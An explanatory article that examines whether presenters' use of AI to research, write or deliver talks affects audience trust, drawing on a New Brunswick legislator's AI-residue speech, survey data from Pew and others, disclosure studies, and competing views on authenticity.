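# Does AI use weaken trust between presenters and audiences?

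## How AI enters a talk, and how trust in a speaker is measured

Presenters (people who address an audience in their own name) now use artificial intelligence to research talks, write and polish speeches, build slides and rehearse. Some also use it to produce the voice or face that the audience hears or sees. Researchers call the wider practice AI-mediated communication, meaning communication between people in which an AI system writes, edits or delivers part of the message. The term covers both a lecturer who asks a chatbot to tighten one paragraph and a company that sends its staff a cloned video of the chief executive. It excludes a private conversation with a chatbot, because the chatbot's messages have no human sender. Researchers disagree about whether the practice weakens an audience's trust in the presenter. Few have run experiments on live talks, so most of the evidence comes from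 written messages, news, recorded lectures and broadcasts.

On 9 June 2026 Bill Oliver, a Progressive Conservative member of the provincial legislature in New Brunswick, Canada, gave a 34-minute speech on Bill 46, according to *Politician Reading AI Residue Reveals a Larger AI Pattern*, a post by the AI-detection company Originality.ai. The order paper of the Legislative Assembly of New Brunswick (2026) lists the bill as the Energy Sector Consumer Advocate Act. *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all* (Beschizza, 2026) quotes the passage in which Oliver warned that citizens often expect more from advocacy offices than those offices have the power to do. He then read out "Here's a more natural, flowing version of that section" and the rest of the sentence, which described the new version as closer to a legislative speech than to a series of short points.

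News outlets, including CBC in *MLA under scrutiny after reading AI-written speech in New Brunswick Legislature* (2026), called Oliver's line an AI prompt. Strictly, a prompt is what the user types, and his line reads like a chatbot's reply introducing a redraft. Counts of the slips differ. La Presse Canadienne's *Le discours d'un député néo-brunswickois tiré de l'IA devient viral* (2026) and Israel National News' *Canadian politician reads AI prompts during legislative speech* (2026) both give three. *Incident 1607* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, lists two, about 20 and 26 minutes into the speech.

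Nobody in the chamber seems to have noticed. La Presse Canadienne reported that the legislature's recording shows no other member reacting. The speech drew wide attention only in late July, about six weeks later, after a clip appeared on a New Brunswick forum on Reddit. The reactions there were harsh. Ali (2026), in *Canadian MLA uses AI very unintelligently, goes viral*, quoted one user who wrote "We hold high schoolers to a higher standard regarding AI" and who thought Oliver lacked the decency to write his own speech. Another joked that he was waiting for an AI prompt before making a statement.

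Oliver issued one on 29 July. He acknowledged that he had used AI to help prepare the speech and had not reread the text carefully enough, so the chatbot's suggestions were still in the copy he printed. He added that AI should never replace people's ability to express their thoughts and convictions, and that the substance of the speech reflected his own feelings. La Presse Canadienne also reported warnings that undisclosed AI use erodes public trust.

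Oliver's audience learned of the AI use through exposure, meaning from a slip or from someone else. Disclosure, where the presenter or a label tells the audience, can have different effects. The case shows that exposure can bring ridicule, but not how much trust Oliver lost or why. People who post angry comments are not a representative sample of his constituents, and nobody asked them beforehand what they thought of him. They may have been angry that he used AI, that he kept quiet about it, or that he gave the speech without having read it first. The last would also have been embarrassing with a human speechwriter's notes.

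### The stages at which AI can enter

AI can enter a talk at any point from the first search for material to the delivery itself, and each point leaves different traces.

| Stage | What the AI system does | What the audience can observe | What the audience cannot observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Finds and summarises material, suggests examples | A wrong figure or a non-existent source, if somebody checks | Whether the presenter read the material |
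| Drafting | Writes some or all of the text on request | Stock phrasing, or a stray line like Oliver's | Who chose the arguments and the words |
| Polishing | Rewrites text that already exists | Prose smoother than the presenter's usual style | The earlier version, and how far it changed |
| Slides | Produces layouts, images and charts | Visual flaws, such as garbled lettering in a picture | Whether the presenter checked the content |
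| Rehearsal coaching | Comments on pace and filler words, poses practice questions | At most, a better delivery | That any coaching took place |
| Live prompting | Sends lines or answers to a screen or earpiece during the talk | Pauses, reading eyes, sudden changes in fluency | Where an answer came from |
| Synthetic voice or face | Generates the delivery from a script | Odd intonation or lip movement, if the system is weak | Whether the presenter wrote or approved the script |

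Most of the signs in the third column can have causes other than AI. A teleprompter also makes a speaker's eyes move as if reading, a good human editor also produces smooth prose, and politicians have long read out words that their staff wrote. A leftover chatbot reply points almost unmistakably to AI, but it may not show how much the AI contributed. Oliver's line implies that a chatbot turned short points into flowing prose for some section of his speech. It doesn't show who wrote those points, so the chatbot may have only polished his argument or may have drafted it too. His statement that the substance reflected his own feelings is consistent with either possibility, since people can sincerely agree with a text they did not write.

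Listeners can roughly test whether a presenter understands the material by asking questions afterwards. A presenter who only read out a script will often struggle to defend it, while one who thought the matter through usually can, even if software polished the wording. Live prompting weakens this test because AI may supply the answers as well as the script. A recorded synthetic presenter (an AI-generated voice, avatar or clone that delivers the content) removes the test entirely.

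### Trust, credibility and authenticity

Trust here means willingness to rely on a presenter, for example by acting on their advice or believing a promise. Researchers seldom observe this directly. They usually give people a questionnaire and average the answers. The communication scholars James McCroskey and Jason Teven published a widely used one in 1999. Respondents rate a speaker on seven-point scales that run between opposites. Six scales concern competence (intelligent or unintelligent), six concern honesty, and six concern goodwill (cares about me or doesn't).

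Source credibility is how believable the audience finds the presenter. It overlaps heavily with trust, and many studies measure both with the same questions, though a listener can find a speaker believable without risking anything on that judgment. Message credibility is how believable the audience finds the content, regardless of who presents it. Perceived authenticity is the audience's belief that the words express what the presenter thinks, feels or has lived through. AI help can weaken this connection between the presenter and the words without making the words less true.

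Suppose a head teacher explains to parents why their school has to close. She sets out the enrolment figures and the repair bill clearly, then says she has lain awake over the decision for weeks. The next day a parent finds out that a chatbot wrote the whole address, including the line about lying awake. The figures are still sound, and a parent who checks them against the council's accounts will still rate the message as credible. Perceived authenticity, however, falls sharply. The components of source credibility change by different amounts. Parents may rate the head teacher's competence almost as highly as before, but rate her honesty and goodwill much lower. Whether they still trust her depends on what they need from her. They may trust the date she gives for the last day of term but not her promise to fight for places at the next school.

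Researchers would find almost no damage if they asked these parents only about the message, but a lot if they asked only about sincerity. When two studies of AI use seem to contradict each other, it helps to check first which of these each one measured.

### The label experiment

Researchers use the label experiment to isolate the effect of knowing that AI was used. They show everyone the same content and vary only what they say about its author. To test the head teacher's speech, a researcher would film it once, recruit 200 people and randomly assign each person to one of two groups. Before watching the film, one group would read that the head teacher wrote the speech herself, and the other would read that an AI system wrote it for her. Both groups would then fill in the same questionnaire, which would end by asking who wrote the speech, to identify anyone who missed the label. The disclosure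 penalty is the first group's mean rating minus the second group's, which measures how far ratings fall when an audience is told about the AI use.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in how much they like head teachers or dislike chatbots. Both groups watch the same film, so any difference between them must come from the label or from chance, not from the film's clarity or mistakes.

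The method is older than AI. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss, psychologists at Yale, published an experiment in which students read the same articles attributed to either trusted or distrusted sources. An article on atomic submarines, for example, was attributed to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Students were more likely to judge a text unfair when it was attributed to the distrusted source.

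Comparing a real AI-written speech with a real human-written one measures the combined effect of the text and what the audience knows about who wrote it. The AI text might be clearer or blander, for example. Some researchers therefore put each label on each text, which takes four groups. The mean trust ratings below are invented and use a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Audience told that a person wrote it | Audience told that AI wrote it |
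|---|---|---|
| Text that a person wrote | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Text that AI wrote | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The AI label lowers the rating by 0.6 points in each row, and AI writing raises it by 0.2 points in each column. Comparing only the two truthful cases, a person's text labelled as a person's (5.0) and an AI text labelled as AI's (4.6), shows a loss of just 0.4, because the gain from the writing hides part of the loss from the label. Presenters who pass AI text off as human work get the highest rating in the table, as long as nobody finds out.

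The design has weak points. Live audiences are rarely told outright, as they listen, whether AI was involved, and a label probably makes participants think about AI more than they otherwise would. If the comparison group reads nothing about authorship, some of its members may suspect AI anyway, which would shrink the measured penalty. Participants are often strangers to the speaker with nothing at stake, whereas a legislator's voters may have years of other evidence about him. A label is also closer to disclosure than to the kind of exposure Oliver went through.

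Surveys such as the Pew Research Center's ask people how they would react to AI use. Respondents have to imagine a speech, and someone who pictures one written entirely by AI will answer differently from someone who pictures one with corrected grammar. Because the question names AI, the answer may express a view of AI in general. People can also be wrong about how they would react. In a label experiment, the researcher compares two groups' ratings of a speech they have just heard, so participants don't have to predict their reactions or even know that the label influenced them.

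Surveys are still better for some purposes. A polling organisation can question a representative sample of a whole country and ask what people think a presenter owes them, which is hard to infer from a rating of one film. But if 60 out of 100 respondents say they would trust an AI-assisted speaker less, that figure measures how many people expect their trust to fall, not how far it would fall.

### Reading an effect size

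A penalty of 0.6 points is hard to judge until one knows how much ratings vary from person to person. Researchers therefore divide it by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between an individual's rating and the group's mean. The result is an effect size called Cohen's d. Suppose that in the two-group experiment mean trust is 5.0 among people who read that the head teacher wrote her speech and 4.4 among people who read that AI did, with a standard deviation of 1.2 in both groups:

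d = (5.0 − 4.4) / 1.2 = 0.5

The two means are half a standard deviation apart. If ratings varied more widely, with a standard deviation of 2.0, the same 0.6-point difference would give a d of only 0.3. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the units, so d also allows a rough comparison between a study that used a seven-point scale and one that used a scale from 0 to 100. The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, as a rule of thumb for when nothing better is available.

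A d of 0.5 leaves a lot of overlap between the two groups. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the AI-label group gives a lower rating than about 69 per cent of the other group. But if one person is picked at random from each group, the one who read the AI label gives the higher rating about 36 times in 100. The AI-label group's mean of 4.4 is also above the midpoint of the scale, so that group trusts the head teacher less than the other group does but, on average, does not distrust her.

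The same measured effect can be more or less certain depending on how many people were studied. With 100 people in each group, a measured d of 0.5 has a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) of about 0.2 to 0.8. With 20 people in each group, the interval is about −0.1 to 1.1, which is compatible with both no penalty and a very large one.

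## What audiences and presenters say worries them

Pollsters usually study reactions to AI-written speeches by asking people to imagine one. Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* describes a survey of 5,023 US adults, held from 9 to 15 June 2025. Respondents imagined learning that AI had done something people traditionally do, and said how this would affect them. All belonged to a standing panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses.

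For the speech question, respondents imagined listening to a candidate for office in their area and liking what the candidate said. The question continued, "Later, you find out the candidate used artificial intelligence (AI) to write their speech." Respondents could answer that this would make them feel more favourable toward the candidate, less favourable, or no different. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) gives the results for all seven scenarios, each shown to about half of the sample.

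| What respondents imagined | What they rated | Worse (%) | Better (%) | No change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking a candidate's speech, then finding out the candidate used AI to write it | The candidate | 71 | 3 | 25 |
| Applying for a loan and learning that AI will decide | Applying for the loan | 57 | 8 | 35 |
| Learning a lot from an article on a familiar news site, then finding out AI wrote it | Confidence in what they learned | 56 | 7 | 36 |
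| Really liking a painting, then finding out AI made it | The painting | 49 | 3 | 48 |
| Getting a promising treatment from a doctor, then finding out AI recommended it | What the doctor told them | 45 | 13 | 41 |
| Getting helpful customer service online, then realising it came from a chatbot | The customer experience | 41 | 6 | 53 |
| Really liking a song, then finding out AI created it | The song | 38 | 3 | 58 |

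The speech drew the worst reaction by 14 points. About 2,500 people answered each question, so the margin of error is a little over two percentage points, and the gap is too large to be due to chance.

Younger people objected more to AI art. Among adults under 30, 66 per cent said they would like the painting less, compared with 36 per cent of those aged 65 and over. For the song, the figures were 53 and 26 per cent. If people objected mainly because the technology was new to them, one would expect the opposite. White adults were more negative than Black and Hispanic adults about the painting and the news article. Pew's summary gives no such breakdown for the speech, and the age pattern may not carry over from art to politics.

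### Why the speech did worst

The speech question differs from the others in several ways. Respondents rated the candidate in the speech question, but the work itself in the painting and song questions. People can still enjoy a song while thinking less of someone who passed it off as their own, and the song question mentions no such person. Pew didn't ask whether people would find the speech itself less convincing, so the 71 per cent is closer to a measure of source credibility than of message credibility.

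The doctor question also involves a professional who passes on AI's work and a listener who finds out later, but only 45 per cent reacted badly, and 13 per cent said they would feel better, the highest share for any scenario. So hidden AI use by a professional does not always provoke as strong a reaction as the speech did. Patients mostly want a treatment that works, and AI might improve their chances of getting one. Voters listen to a speech partly to learn what the candidate thinks and cares about, and a chatbot's text is poor evidence of either. If that is what bothered respondents, the damage is mainly to perceived authenticity. For the news article, respondents said how confident they would be in what they had learned, so a different worry, factual errors, could account for much of the 56 per cent.

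Dislike of AI in politics probably added to the effect. In the same survey, 60 per cent said AI should play no role at all in decisions about how to govern the country, while 12 per cent said the same about forecasting the weather. Pew asked no comparable question about a lecture or a best man's speech, so its figures can't show how much of the objection is to AI-written speeches in general and how much is to politicians using AI.

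The question's wording may also have raised the figure. Pew's summary describes a candidate who used AI to "help write" a speech, but the question left out "help". But this would not explain why the speech did worse than the painting, since respondents read that AI had made the painting outright.

### Campaigns and parliaments

Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) found a milder reaction. The polling company, which sponsored the survey itself, asked 1,000 US adults from 13 to 18 May 2026 how they would react if they discovered that a campaign had used AI to write materials like websites, advertisements and scripts for canvassers. Just under 45 per cent said they would be less likely to support the candidate, and about half of those said much less likely. Another 44 per cent said it would make no difference, and 11 per cent said they would be more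 likely to support the candidate.

Pew and Verasight asked different questions, so the gap between 45 and 71 per cent doesn't show that Americans became less worried in the eleven months between the polls. Pew asked about favourability and Verasight about support, and a loyal party voter can think less of a candidate and still vote for them. The mention of a campaign website also makes the results hard to compare, because few people take one to be the candidate's own words.

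Nearly 74 per cent of Verasight's respondents said the law or the rules should always require a campaign to disclose that it used AI to write, edit or generate its messages. A further 10 per cent wanted this only for images, video or audio, and 8 per cent only for misleading content. Under 4 per cent opposed any requirement. Since 55 per cent said AI use would not make them less likely to support a candidate, at least 29 per cent must want disclosure every time without expecting AI use to reduce their support. They may see disclosure as good manners, or want it so that they know how to read the message.

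*Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports survey evidence that people in the United Kingdom and Japan were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resisted handing democratic decisions to machines. The article mentions the British MP Tom Tugendhat, who criticised colleagues for drafting parliamentary speeches with ChatGPT and warned them against outsourcing their judgement. Speeches are hard to classify because a member who has already decided how to vote may use the chatbot only to make sentences clearer, but asking it what to argue hands over some of the deciding. Britons are harsher about AI-generated actors. In YouGov's July 2026 poll, *Half of Britons have seen AI-generated actors in ads*, 78 per cent said they would trust a brand less for using them.

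### Sermons, weddings and business talks

A sermon is a better test than a campaign website because preachers speak in person to people who know them. A Lifeway Research study, reported by Acts Social, found that 61 per cent of US Protestant churchgoers were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, and that congregations were deeply divided over whether pastors should use AI to prepare sermons. Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026) also described pastors and churchgoers as having mixed views but not being completely opposed. The 61 per cent figure measures concern about the religion, which someone can have while fully trusting their own pastor. Still, Pew found that 73 per cent of US adults wanted AI to have no role in advising people about their faith in God, the highest share for any of the ten areas it listed.

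Many pastors share the concern and use AI anyway. In *New Research* by Barna, a firm that studies US churches, 24 per cent of pastors said they write or edit sermons with AI's help, while 71 per cent felt cautious about AI and 40 per cent felt conflicted. Barna says that sermon writing with AI has nearly doubled since 2024, but its earlier figure of 12 per cent counted pastors who were comfortable with the practice, not those who did it. Michigan Public's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons* (2025) reports that 43 per cent in that earlier survey saw merits in AI for sermon preparation and research. Naomi Sease Carriker, a Lutheran pastor in North Carolina, explained the practical appeal by comparing the weekly sermon to "a mini research paper".

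About 70 per cent of pastors worried that AI could diminish congregants' trust in them, though few expected it to replace them outright, according to Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God*. The same article cites a study in which around 60 per cent of church leaders used AI personally at least a few times a month. Pushpay, which sells technology to churches, commissioned that study, and Barna states that 644 of the 1,306 respondents came through Pushpay's invitations. Those respondents may well use more technology than other church leaders.

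The available wedding surveys also come from companies with something to sell. Speechy, which sells both human speechwriting and an AI speech tool, based its *Wedding Speech 2026* on 234 couples due to marry that year. Nearly a quarter of the grooms would consider using AI to help write their speech, but only 6 per cent of the brides would be happy for their partner to do so. Even if a bride from every couple answered, that 6 per cent would be about 14 women. Speechy's founder, Heidi Ellert-McDermott, says the brides fear generic or clichéd speeches, which she says the right tool prevents. But a bride might equally object to a beautiful speech because she wanted to hear what her husband would come up with by himself, and the published figures don't separate the two objections.

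The jeweller Queensmith surveyed couples about AI and their vows. The most common reason for using AI, given by 72 per cent, was not knowing where to start or what to say, according to Your East Anglian Wedding's *Experts Warn Against Using AI for Wedding Vows*. English Wedding's *Are we losing the art of writing heartfelt, personal wedding speeches* reports that 41 per cent wanted their words to sound better and 25 per cent wanted them more romantic or poetic. Two-thirds said they would tell their partner about AI help, 28 per cent would tell only if asked, and 6 per cent never would.

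Executives may be less worried, though the evidence is thin. Pro Rhetoric's *Human Corporate Speechwriters* examines a survey by the polling firm HarrisX and the trade publisher Ragan, whose promoters announced that chief executives now prefer AI to human speechwriters. HarrisX confirmed that the survey had asked about a "top-tier communications professional", and that its sample mixed large, medium and small organisations. Pro Rhetoric objects that mostly the heads of very large companies employ speechwriters, so for many of the others the alternative to AI was no speechwriter. It also doubts that executives would take a ChatGPT speech to Davos, where audiences expect a talk written for the speaker and the occasion. Pro Rhetoric has a stake in the future of speechwriting, but its criticism of the sample is still valid.

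### What presenters fear losing

Interviews with presenters bring out reasons that fixed-answer polls can miss. For *Why is AI not a Panacea for Data Workers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 analysts, researchers and others who turn data into talks and reports, mostly with slides. The interviews took place in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Fourteen interviewees wanted AI to take over repetitive tasks such as plotting charts and adjusting layouts, which one interviewee called "dirty work".

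Two of the 18 interviewees worried about their relationships with clients. A business analyst in finance said that a pitch should let clients feel that the team has its own insights and good character, and he doubted that AI could do this for him. A consultant thought that if AI both made and presented his stories, clients might "question your value" and be less willing to hire the team. Others pointed out they would have to answer for AI's mistakes. But five were happy for AI to share their work in one-way formats such as videos, where no one could argue back. Only seven of the 18 had used a chatbot, so many were speculating.

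In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to describe one recent AI-assisted task that felt like their own and one that did not. People felt ownership when they led the process or rewrote what the AI gave them, and lost that feeling when they only approved the output. "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge," one wrote. Some disowned texts because the voice was wrong; one said a text "sounded nothing like me" and that AI's emails sound "very vanilla".

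Respondents could feel that work was their own even when AI had helped with it. Of the tasks that felt like their own, they said they could definitely have done 42 per cent without AI, compared with 63 per cent of the tasks that didn't. Two respondents who could not draw had long wanted to make children's books or graphic novels, and they felt strongly attached to the results once AI had illustrated them. But when people could not understand or evaluate what AI had produced, they did not feel it was theirs and felt little responsibility for defending it. This matters for presenters because they may have to defend their material when the audience asks questions.

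The survey sample was small and unusual. Of the 117 people who began, 64 described at least one task and 52 finished. Wei and colleagues recruited through their professional networks, social media and university mailing lists, so most respondents were highly educated and used AI heavily. Even so, some reported feeling ashamed of using it. One said they would "probably be ashamed to admit using the tools", and another explained, "Not that I'm not proud, but there is a stigma." If heavy users feel this, presenters who use AI only occasionally may feel it more, although they may also feel it less because they have less AI use to admit.

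In the answers about disclosure, respondents worried most often about losing credit. They feared that people would conclude they had done no work or couldn't think for themselves. In *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of crediting AI on social media, one creator had used AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout. The creator saw this as a minor adjustment and did not disclose it, fearing that a label would make viewers assume AI had generated the whole post and scroll past. Another creator recalled the backlash against an animator who had used AI only to calibrate colours.

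Colleagues are also an audience when they have to explain their ideas to one another. In *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) worked with ten writers and ten visual designers from the South Korean games industry. Participants thought AI could translate between words and pictures and ease some of the strain of working with people from another discipline. They also saw risks to their reputations and feared that team members would talk to each other less. If a writer uses an AI-made sketch to make everything clear, she might never have the conversation that would lead the designer to trust her judgement.

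### Being mistaken for a machine

Presenters who avoid AI may still be suspected of using it. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes how Reddit users accused Jenny Campbell of being a chatbot when she replied to a serious question about mental health. Such mistakes could become more common as AI changes how people write. Morteza Dehghani, a University of Southern California professor who oversaw a study of the subject, told Axios (*AI is changing how we write and speak*, 2026) that people get used to AI's polished and predictable language. He said even those who don't use AI then start to write like it because they want their prose to seem powerful.

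*People are starting to fear sounding like AI*, a press release from Use.AI, reports the company's survey of 12,657 people in the United States, the European Union, Latin America and the United Kingdom. Of these, 46 per cent worried that others might mistake their writing for AI's, and 39 per cent had changed how they write to avoid this. The release describes people shortening sentences, removing long dashes and adding small imperfections. Use.AI sells access to AI models, and its release gives neither the sampling method nor the full wording of the questions, so the percentages deserve little weight. The behaviour is plausible, and if it is common, some presenters are making their talks rougher to protect their credibility.

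### Why presenters keep quiet

Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave 727 people short descriptions of situations in which someone reads or writes a text made with AI's help. People taking the reader's side were more likely to call disclosure necessary than those taking the writer's. The text's purpose, whether to let readers evaluate the writer, to teach them or to entertain them, made no overall difference.

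When the writer had let AI take the lead instead of deliberately steering it, readers saw more need for disclosure and writers saw less. This suggests that presenters may not volunteer the information when audiences most want it. The finding fits poorly with the answers that Wei and colleagues collected, where the people most willing to disclose were worried about taking too much credit. One of them would "absolutely mention" that AI had generated nearly everything. But the studies measured different things, since a person can be willing to disclose something without thinking it necessary. Wei's respondents were also talking about their own work, where conscience may matter more than it does in a short description of somebody else's.

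Some people keep quiet about using AI for reasons that have less to do with shame. Fang and colleagues note that many AI policies give too little guidance on how to disclose its use, and cite earlier research in which people were less likely to credit AI than a human collaborator. Wei's respondents adjusted to their surroundings. Some would tell colleagues but not clients, and one worked for a company that encouraged AI use. A lecturer would not share a failed AI experiment with colleagues who "won't hear anything bad against it". Several people objected more to the usual bare label than to disclosure itself, and would admit to using AI if they could explain how limited their use was.

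### What answers about imagined cases can show

Answers like these record what people say about imagined cases, not how they behave in a room, and Pew's 71 per cent could reflect either a small or a large average fall in opinion. Suppose respondents rated the candidate on a seven-point scale, and everyone who expected to change their view moved by the same amount. With 71 per cent moving down and 3 per cent moving up, the average would fall by only 0.2 points if each person moved 0.3 points, but by nearly 1.4 if each moved two.

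Imagining a speech also leaves out most of what a listener would use to judge it. Pew's respondents read that they had liked the speech, but they had no voice, argument or history with the candidate to weigh against the news about AI. They also knew for certain that AI had written it. The legislators who sat through Bill Oliver's speech in New Brunswick heard him read a chatbot's remark, and the recording shows none of them reacting. Respondents could also disapprove without consequence, whereas a voter who abandons a candidate has to find another one.

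The speech result would be much easier to interpret if Pew had also asked how people would feel on finding out that a paid speechwriter had written the candidate's words. If 60 per cent disliked that too, most of the 71 per cent would simply want politicians to write their own speeches, whereas if only 10 per cent did, the objection would mainly be to AI.

Presenters usually describe the penalty they expect, which may be larger or smaller than the one an audience would impose. Experiments on disclosure are needed to find out which. Presenters who hide their AI use are also probably less likely to volunteer to discuss it with a researcher. Expecting a penalty can change a presenter's behaviour even if the expectation is wrong. A presenter who believes that most of her listeners would think less of her for using AI has a reason to say nothing, and if they later find out from someone else, she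 will have to explain her silence as well as her AI use.

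## Three views of whether AI use damages the relationship

People who argue about AI-written speeches mostly take one of three positions. On the breach view, using AI is wrong in itself, because an audience gives its attention in return for the presenter's own thought and care. On the label view, the words do no harm until someone says AI wrote them, so the problem is prejudice against AI or the way people label AI-written work. On the delegation view, the harm depends on the occasion and on what the presenter handed over to AI. Many people hold a mixture of these views, and even the breach view's most forceful proponents allow some uses of AI.

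### The breach view

This complaint has a slogan, "ai;dr" ("AI, didn't read"), adapted from "tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read"). According to *AI;DR* (Furze, 2026), a Mastodon user proposed it as a joke in September 2024, but it caught on only in February 2026, after a developer used it about a long resignation letter by a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Two days later, a post by a pseudonymous programmer called Sid reached the front page of the technology forum Hacker News. Landymore, in *There's a Grim New Expression*, quotes Sid's central question: "Why should I bother to read something someone else couldn't be bothered to write?"

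The argument treats reading or listening as an exchange in which the audience gives time and the author gives thought. An author who leaves the thinking to a chatbot takes the audience's time and gives little in return, however good the content is. The blog post *The social contract of writing* describes readers as infuriated even by generated text that is correct and properly researched.

The computer company Oxide gives a further reason in its staff guidelines on language models. Readers normally assume that a text took more work to write than it takes to read. They keep at a difficult passage because they trust that the writer understood it, but if a chatbot wrote it, perhaps nobody did. The audience at a talk depends on this assumption even more than readers do because it can't go back over a hard passage, although it can ask questions at the end.

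David Murray, founder and executive director of the Professional Speechwriters Association, applies the argument to speeches in InsideHook's *The “Agony” or ChatGPT* (2026). He said that when he gave a wedding speech as the brother-in-law, the family wanted him to think hard about the people he was going to describe. "The more agony goes in, the more beauty comes out," he said. He suggests that speakers ask themselves whether the speech is sacred to them. He thinks a community's invitation to give a eulogy or a toast deserves the agony.

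Murray also thinks the struggle to write improves the decision behind a speech. In a post for the Professional Speechwriters Association soon after ChatGPT's launch, he recalled how Ted Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter, drafted a paragraph during the Cuban Missile Crisis that would have publicly offered the Soviet Union an ill-advised deal. Sorensen dropped the paragraph, and the idea with it, because "It just wouldn't write". A chatbot can write a fluent paragraph for almost any idea, so a presenter who relies on one may miss the warning that difficulty in writing can give.

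In *Don't let AI give your eulogy* (2026), Grant Blashki, an associate professor at the University of Melbourne, describes a speech at a colleague's retirement that was beautifully written, generous and "utterly lifeless". He thinks everyone had sensed the use of AI by about the third paragraph, though he doesn't say whether the speaker confirmed it. He argues that people start with a feeling, such as grief or pride, and use words to convey it to someone else, whereas AI starts with the words and has no feeling to convey. He accepts that people are poor at spotting AI text in blind tests, but he thinks mourners notice when a speech lacks the person they know and came to hear.

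The breach view is more convincing about care than about effort. Murray's example of a great speech is the one Robert F. Kennedy improvised in Indianapolis on 4 April 1968, after learning of Martin Luther King Jr.'s assassination. Kennedy quoted the Greek playwright Aeschylus to a crowd in shock, which Murray thinks no speechwriter or chatbot would have advised, but he had no time to agonise over a draft. Similarly, Alberto says in *It’s AI, so I Didn’t Read* that Dostoevsky wrote some of his best stories in an afternoon without readers feeling cheated. Alberto concludes that writers owe their readers intention but needn't have struggled. If so, a presenter who knows exactly what she wants to say and uses AI to say it sooner may not have broken any agreement.

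### The label view

In February 2023, after a fatal shooting at Michigan State University, Vanderbilt University emailed its students about the importance of taking care of each other. The senders admitted in tiny type at the bottom that they had paraphrased the message from ChatGPT. Students objected at once, and the university apologised and opened an investigation (Anderson (2026), in *What if I told you the ‘AI slop’ debate*). But the philosopher Kelly Weirich found nothing objectionable in the wording or insincere in the content (Weirich (2023), in *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing*). Without that disclosure, the email might well have passed for ordinary university prose.

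Supporters of the label view start from cases where an audience's opinion drops after it learns that AI wrote a text. Since the text hasn't changed, they argue, the drop must come from what people believe about AI. The University of Michigan reports that Jiaqi Zhu and her co-author Molnar found such a drop when they told readers that AI had generated messages like an emailed apology.

Some supporters of AI use blame prejudice. In *AI disclosure*, Webb-Davies argues that people are biased against AI writing, and that whether a writer used AI is nobody else's business. In a reply to a critic, Webb-Davies also rejected the idea that time equals care. Because of ADHD, Webb-Davies writes slowly, and the extra hours mostly bring frustration, shame and pain. Webb-Davies used AI to help with some blog posts, which took just as long as the others, but refuses to say which. Alberto similarly waited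 until the last lines of the essay about "ai;dr" to tell readers that AI had helped to write it.

Budd (2026) sees unfairness as well as prejudice in the "ai;dr" complaint, which he answers in *If you can’t be bothered to write it*. When he ran the design company Clearleft, colleagues restructured and rewrote parts of his articles. He has mild dyslexia and found this very useful. He now works alone, dictates his thoughts to ChatGPT and revises the result, sometimes over a few dozen exchanges. He thinks a rule against AI help mainly silences people who can't afford staff, since senior leaders have communications teams and politicians have speechwriters.

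*Dream machine* (2026) describes "AI shaming" in the creative industries as a way of policing professional boundaries. Mei, an academic writer in *Beyond the Human-AI Binaries* (2025), hid her AI use from hostile colleagues even though she felt its clarity helped her "present my voice". Oxide also condemns shaming in its guidelines, comparing it to interrupting someone's meal to disapprove of what they ordered. Yet it tells its staff not to generate public or personal writing with AI, so people can accept much of the breach view without wanting to shame anyone.

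If audiences are prejudiced against AI use, a presenter may feel justified in not disclosing it. But if a label saying only that AI was used misleads audiences about how much it did, a fuller explanation would help more than silence.

The argument from identical words is incomplete, because new information about a source can be a good reason to trust the same words less. If a doctor recommends a drug in a lecture and the audience later learns that its manufacturer paid her, few people would call it prejudice to trust her recommendation less. To show that the audience is being unfair, supporters of the label view also need to show that the source doesn't matter to what the audience wanted from the words. That seems plausible for directions to the fire exits but much less plausible for wedding vows.

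### The delegation view

Weirich explains why vows and condolences might be special. People use words to do things, such as commit to a promise or repair a relationship with an apology, and some messages do this partly through the act of writing them. Thinking about how to comfort a community is a way of caring for it, so part of the comfort is missing when someone else does the thinking. Weirich calls handing over this thinking "emotional outsourcing". She does not object to such messages for being formulaic, since people can't avoid social scripts altogether, and explicit ones can help neurodivergent people.

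The same reasoning permits many other uses. Oxide's staff may generate what the company calls operational writing, such as documentation, if they verify it, because its readers want it to be correct and hardly care who wrote it. A white paper from the Professional Speechwriters Association recommends AI for turning jargon into plain English and finding blind spots in a draft, and adds that such tasks never involve asking it to write a speech. Murray would use it to search a 300-page document. Blashki accepts it for background information and tidying up, and calls it a potential lifeline for people with dyslexia or those writing in a second language. Murray and Blashki therefore share much of the delegation view, although both would object to uses well short of drafting a whole toast.

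The public seems to make a similar distinction. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people judged AI use far more harshly for love letters and vows than for computer code. The unease predates AI. In *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, Collins mentions a character in George Bernard Shaw's 1898 play *Candida* who jokes about a device for producing love letters, then wonders whether they would mean anything.

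Some people see AI as help with language, even in intimate messages. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) analyses accounts in which people most often described the chatbot as translating a feeling they already had. Others asked it to work out what they felt, which goes well beyond help with language. The people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) mostly took someone's use of AI as a sign of effort. One of them, Kelly, nearly cried when she found out that her mother had asked a chatbot how to talk to her. All of them had used AI for such advice themselves, so they were likely to be lenient. Still, Kelly's mother used the chatbot because she wanted to be closer to her daughter, and it is hard to see how that cheated anyone.

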